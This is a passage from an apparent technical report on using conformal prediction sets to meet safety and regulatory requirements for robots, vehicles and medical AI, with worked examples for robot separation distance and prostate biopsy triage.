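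These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency patient triage.

The FUTURE-AI guideline, a voluntary consensus on trustworthy AI in healthcare, comes closest to requiring the kind of output that conformal prediction provides. Its traceability requirements include calibrated uncertainty outputs, according to Kladny and colleagues. But this can be read as meaning calibrated probabilities, and average coverage of 90% doesn't make the probability of each diagnosis correct. Prediction sets may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for a manufacturer to follow the guideline.

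### Robots and vehicles

Robot makers face one main EU law and a number of standards:

| Text | Status in late 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from 20 January 2027; a 2006 directive applies until then | Control systems that don't create hazards; outside assessment of safety functions that use certain kinds of machine learning |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Standard for industrial robots | Reliable safety functions and protection for people who share the robot's space |
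| ISO 13849 | Standard for machine control systems | Limits on dangerous failures per hour |
| ISO 21448 | Standard for road vehicles | Control of hazards that arise when a system works as designed but perceives or decides wrongly |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification for AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for AI components, with evidence about their data and performance |
| UL 4600 | Standard for autonomous products | A safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe |

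The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment where machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. It is debatable whether this includes a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. A conformal threshold that adjusts itself after every prediction seems to fit the wording better.

For robots near people, the rules include a formula in which a prediction region could play a part. When a robot keeps its distance by watching where people are, the minimum distance is

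distance = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here v_h is the person's speed, taken as 1.6 metres per second unless the sensors measure it, and v_r is the robot's speed. T_r is the system's reaction time, and T_s is the robot's stopping time. B is the robot's stopping distance, and C allows for a hand reaching past the point of detection. The last two terms are the uncertainties in the person's position and the robot's.

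Suppose the reaction takes 0.1 seconds and stopping takes 0.3 seconds, and the robot moves at 1 metre per second. If B is 15 cm, C is 10 cm and Z_r is 1 cm, the distance is 1 metre plus Z_d. A conformal radius of 5 cm for the person's current position would give 1.05 metres, and 28 cm would give 1.28 metres. The formula takes Z_d as a length and sets no limit on how often the person may be outside it. An engineer could enter a region with 90% or 99.99% coverage, and would have to justify the choice separately.

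ISO 21448 deals directly with perception errors, so the Tempe software's labels would count as a hazard under it even though no component had broken. The developer must define an acceptable level of remaining risk and show that the vehicle meets it, but the standard doesn't set one level for every vehicle. UL 4600 likewise leaves the developer to choose measures of safety, which could include coverage, and track them in use.

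Surgical robots fall under medical device rules. In September 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on applications for these robots, and Taylor reports that the agency wants to finalise it quickly.

### Failures per hour and coverage per decision

ISO 13849 sorts safety functions into five performance levels, a to e, each with an upper limit on the average frequency of dangerous failures. Safety functions on industrial robots commonly need level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

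A perception system that makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, misses 360 times an hour at 99% coverage. The table shows the miss rate that each performance level would allow if every miss were a dangerous failure.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Misses allowed at ten decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 360 million |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3.6 billion |
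| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 12 billion |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 36 billion |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 360 billion |

Calibration can't establish failure rates this low. Setting a threshold for level d would take about 36 billion labelled cases, or a million hours (114 years) of recordings at ten cases a second. Demonstrating the rate with 95% confidence would take about three million hours of testing without a failure. Developers of ordinary safety hardware avoid this problem by combining the known failure rates of components with backup channels and self-tests. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a neural network processing an unfamiliar scene.

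Most misses are harmless, however. The robot may be standing still, nobody may be near it, or the set may only confuse two kinds of furniture. A miss can also last just a tenth of a second before the next image corrects it, but coverage does not measure how long misses last. At ten decisions a second, 360 misses an hour could be 360 isolated errors or one continuous failure lasting 36 seconds, which is far more dangerous to a person walking towards the robot.

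The engineer has to estimate each of these factors to work out how many misses lead to dangerous failures. Suppose a person is within reach during 5% of the 360 misses, and in a tenth of those the error would leave the robot moving towards the person. That makes 1.8 dangerous situations an hour. If an independent laser scanner fails to stop the robot once in 10,000 such situations, the rate falls to 0.00018 an hour, which is still 180 times the limit for level d.

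The multiplication is also valid only if the camera and scanner fail independently. If dust disables both in 1% of the dangerous situations, the rate is at least 0.018 an hour, a hundred times the calculated rate. Adding a second camera of the same type would therefore help much less than adding a sensor that works on a different principle.

The gap can be large, as in Thumm and colleagues' system for workers near a robot arm. The system makes 15 predictions a second, so its limit of 1.3% failed predictions would allow about 700 failures an hour, most of which could not lead to a collision.

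A safer arrangement is for a scanner that meets the required performance level to stop the robot without relying on the prediction sets. The sets may make the robot slow down earlier or keep further away, but they can't cancel the scanner's stop. The failure rate of the protective stop then doesn't depend on coverage, and if a set misses a person, the robot loses only an early warning. If the sets instead allow the robot to move closer than it could with the scanner alone, as small prediction regions are meant to do, they become part of the safety function and have to meet its limit.

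A speed limit adds protection, since a slower robot stops sooner and does less damage in a collision. The fallback action needs its own check, because even stopping can be dangerous in traffic. The planner and the brakes also need checks, because they have to act on the prediction set. A safety case has to address all of these as well as the set itself, and coverage is evidence only about the set.

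### A requirement written in numbers

A regulator or hospital could still write a requirement for prediction sets with checkable figures. In an example worked out for this report, a clinic reads 1,000 prostate biopsies a week, 400 of which contain cancer. Its software defers 22% of the biopsies, the same share as in the Stockholm study. No law or standard contains these numbers.

1. Coverage of cancers is at least 99.5%, judged by the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval.
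2. The software defers at most 250 biopsies a week.
3. Every possible set leads to a defined action.
4. Defined events stop the automatic reports and start recalibration.

#### Coverage of the dangerous class

At exactly 99.5% coverage, two cancerous biopsies a week would have prediction sets that omit "cancer". About 480 biopsies a week would get the single answer "benign", so about one in 240 of these answers would be wrong. Fewer than two men a week would have their cancer missed altogether, because another biopsy from the same man may show it. A hospital that wants to limit errors among the benign answers directly can add a selective guarantee.

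The clinic has to calibrate for a higher coverage than it wants to claim. For a fixed calibration set, Kladny and colleagues give a formula for the chance δ that coverage is below 1 − α′ when the nominal target is 1 − α:

δ ≤ P(X ≤ α(m + 1) − 1),

where m is the number of calibration cases and X is the number of successes in m independent trials, each with a success probability of α′. With 1,000 calibration cancers and a nominal target of 99.8%, the right side of the inequality inside the brackets is 1.002. The chance of at most one success in 1,000 trials at 0.5% is 4%. The clinic can therefore be 96% sure of at least 99.5% coverage, as long as new biopsies resemble the calibration biopsies.

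The test then needs separate cases. If the system misses none, 736 cancers are enough for the lower confidence limit to reach 99.5%. With one miss the test needs 1,113, and with two it needs 1,443. But even a system with a true coverage of 99.8% has only a 23% chance of missing none of 736. To give that system an 80% chance of passing, the clinic would need about 3,150 cancers, which is eight weeks of its cases, and could allow up to eight misses.

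These figures assume independent biopsies. If each man contributes three cancerous biopsies and the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the test has to include 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 times as many cancerous biopsies, or about 4,400.

#### A ceiling on deferrals

Without a ceiling on deferrals, the software could satisfy the first requirement by deferring everything. At 22%, it defers 220 biopsies in an average week, which is 18 hours of work if a pathologist needs five minutes for each. If the biopsies were independent, the number would exceed 250 by chance in about 1% of weeks. They aren't independent, so this would happen somewhat more often. If much of the tissue were unfamiliar and the software deferred 80%, as it did with the rare tissue in Stockholm, the pathologist would need 67 hours.

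A ceiling on deferrals is easy to evade if it counts only sets with both classes. The manufacturer could lower the coverage target for benign tissue, so that some sets change from {benign, cancer} to {cancer}. The deferral rate would fall, but a pathologist would still have to read those biopsies to confirm and grade the cancer. The clinic should therefore also limit the total number of biopsies that need a human, which here is about 520 a week (220 deferred and 300 labelled as cancer).

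There may be no threshold that satisfies both the coverage requirement and the ceiling. In that case the classifier isn't good enough for the task, and relaxing the coverage target to save work would defeat the purpose. The 22% deferral rate comes from a threshold that guarantees about 99.7% coverage for cancers, so meeting the nominal target of 99.8% would probably require deferring slightly more.

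#### An action for every set

| Set | Action |
|---|---|
| {benign} | Report as benign; a pathologist reads a random sample of 100 a week |
| {cancer} | A pathologist confirms and grades the cancer |
| {benign, cancer} | A pathologist reads the biopsy within two working days |
| Empty | Scan the slide again; a pathologist reads it whatever the second result |
| No result, for example after a failed scan | Treat as deferred and include in the weekly count |

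The software must not default to a benign report when the prediction set is empty, and a second scan must not give it another chance to issue one. The time limit matters because deferred patients are the ones whose results would be late in a busy week.

#### When to recalibrate

The clinic should recalibrate the software before using it on slides from a new scanner, stain or supplying laboratory. It should also investigate after two consecutive weeks with more than 250 deferrals. Neither rule would catch a change that makes the software give wrong answers with high confidence, so the clinic also needs the random sample of benign answers.

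At the tolerated rate of one error in 240, the clinic would expect fewer than two missed cancers among the 400 answers sampled in four weeks. If it stops the automatic reports when it finds five, it would have a 2.7% chance of a false alarm in each four-week period and a 30% chance of at least one in a year. If the error rate had risen fourfold, the clinic would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase within one period. Waiting for six missed cancers would reduce the yearly chance of a false alarm to 9%, but the chance of detection would fall to 66%.

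After a stop, pathologists would read all 1,000 biopsies a week until the clinic had 1,000 newly labelled cancers for calibration, which would take two and a half weeks. A clinic with a tenth of the patients would need 25 weeks, then more than a year to repeat the full test. Small clinics would have to share calibration data with others that use the same scanner and staining, or accept a weaker claim about coverage.

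Recalibration also changes an authorised device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final but also only advice, lets a manufacturer agree on such changes in advance. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan describes which modifications the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. For this clinic, the plan could keep the network fixed and let only the threshold change. It could also specify the number of new cancers, the nominal target and the test the new threshold must pass.
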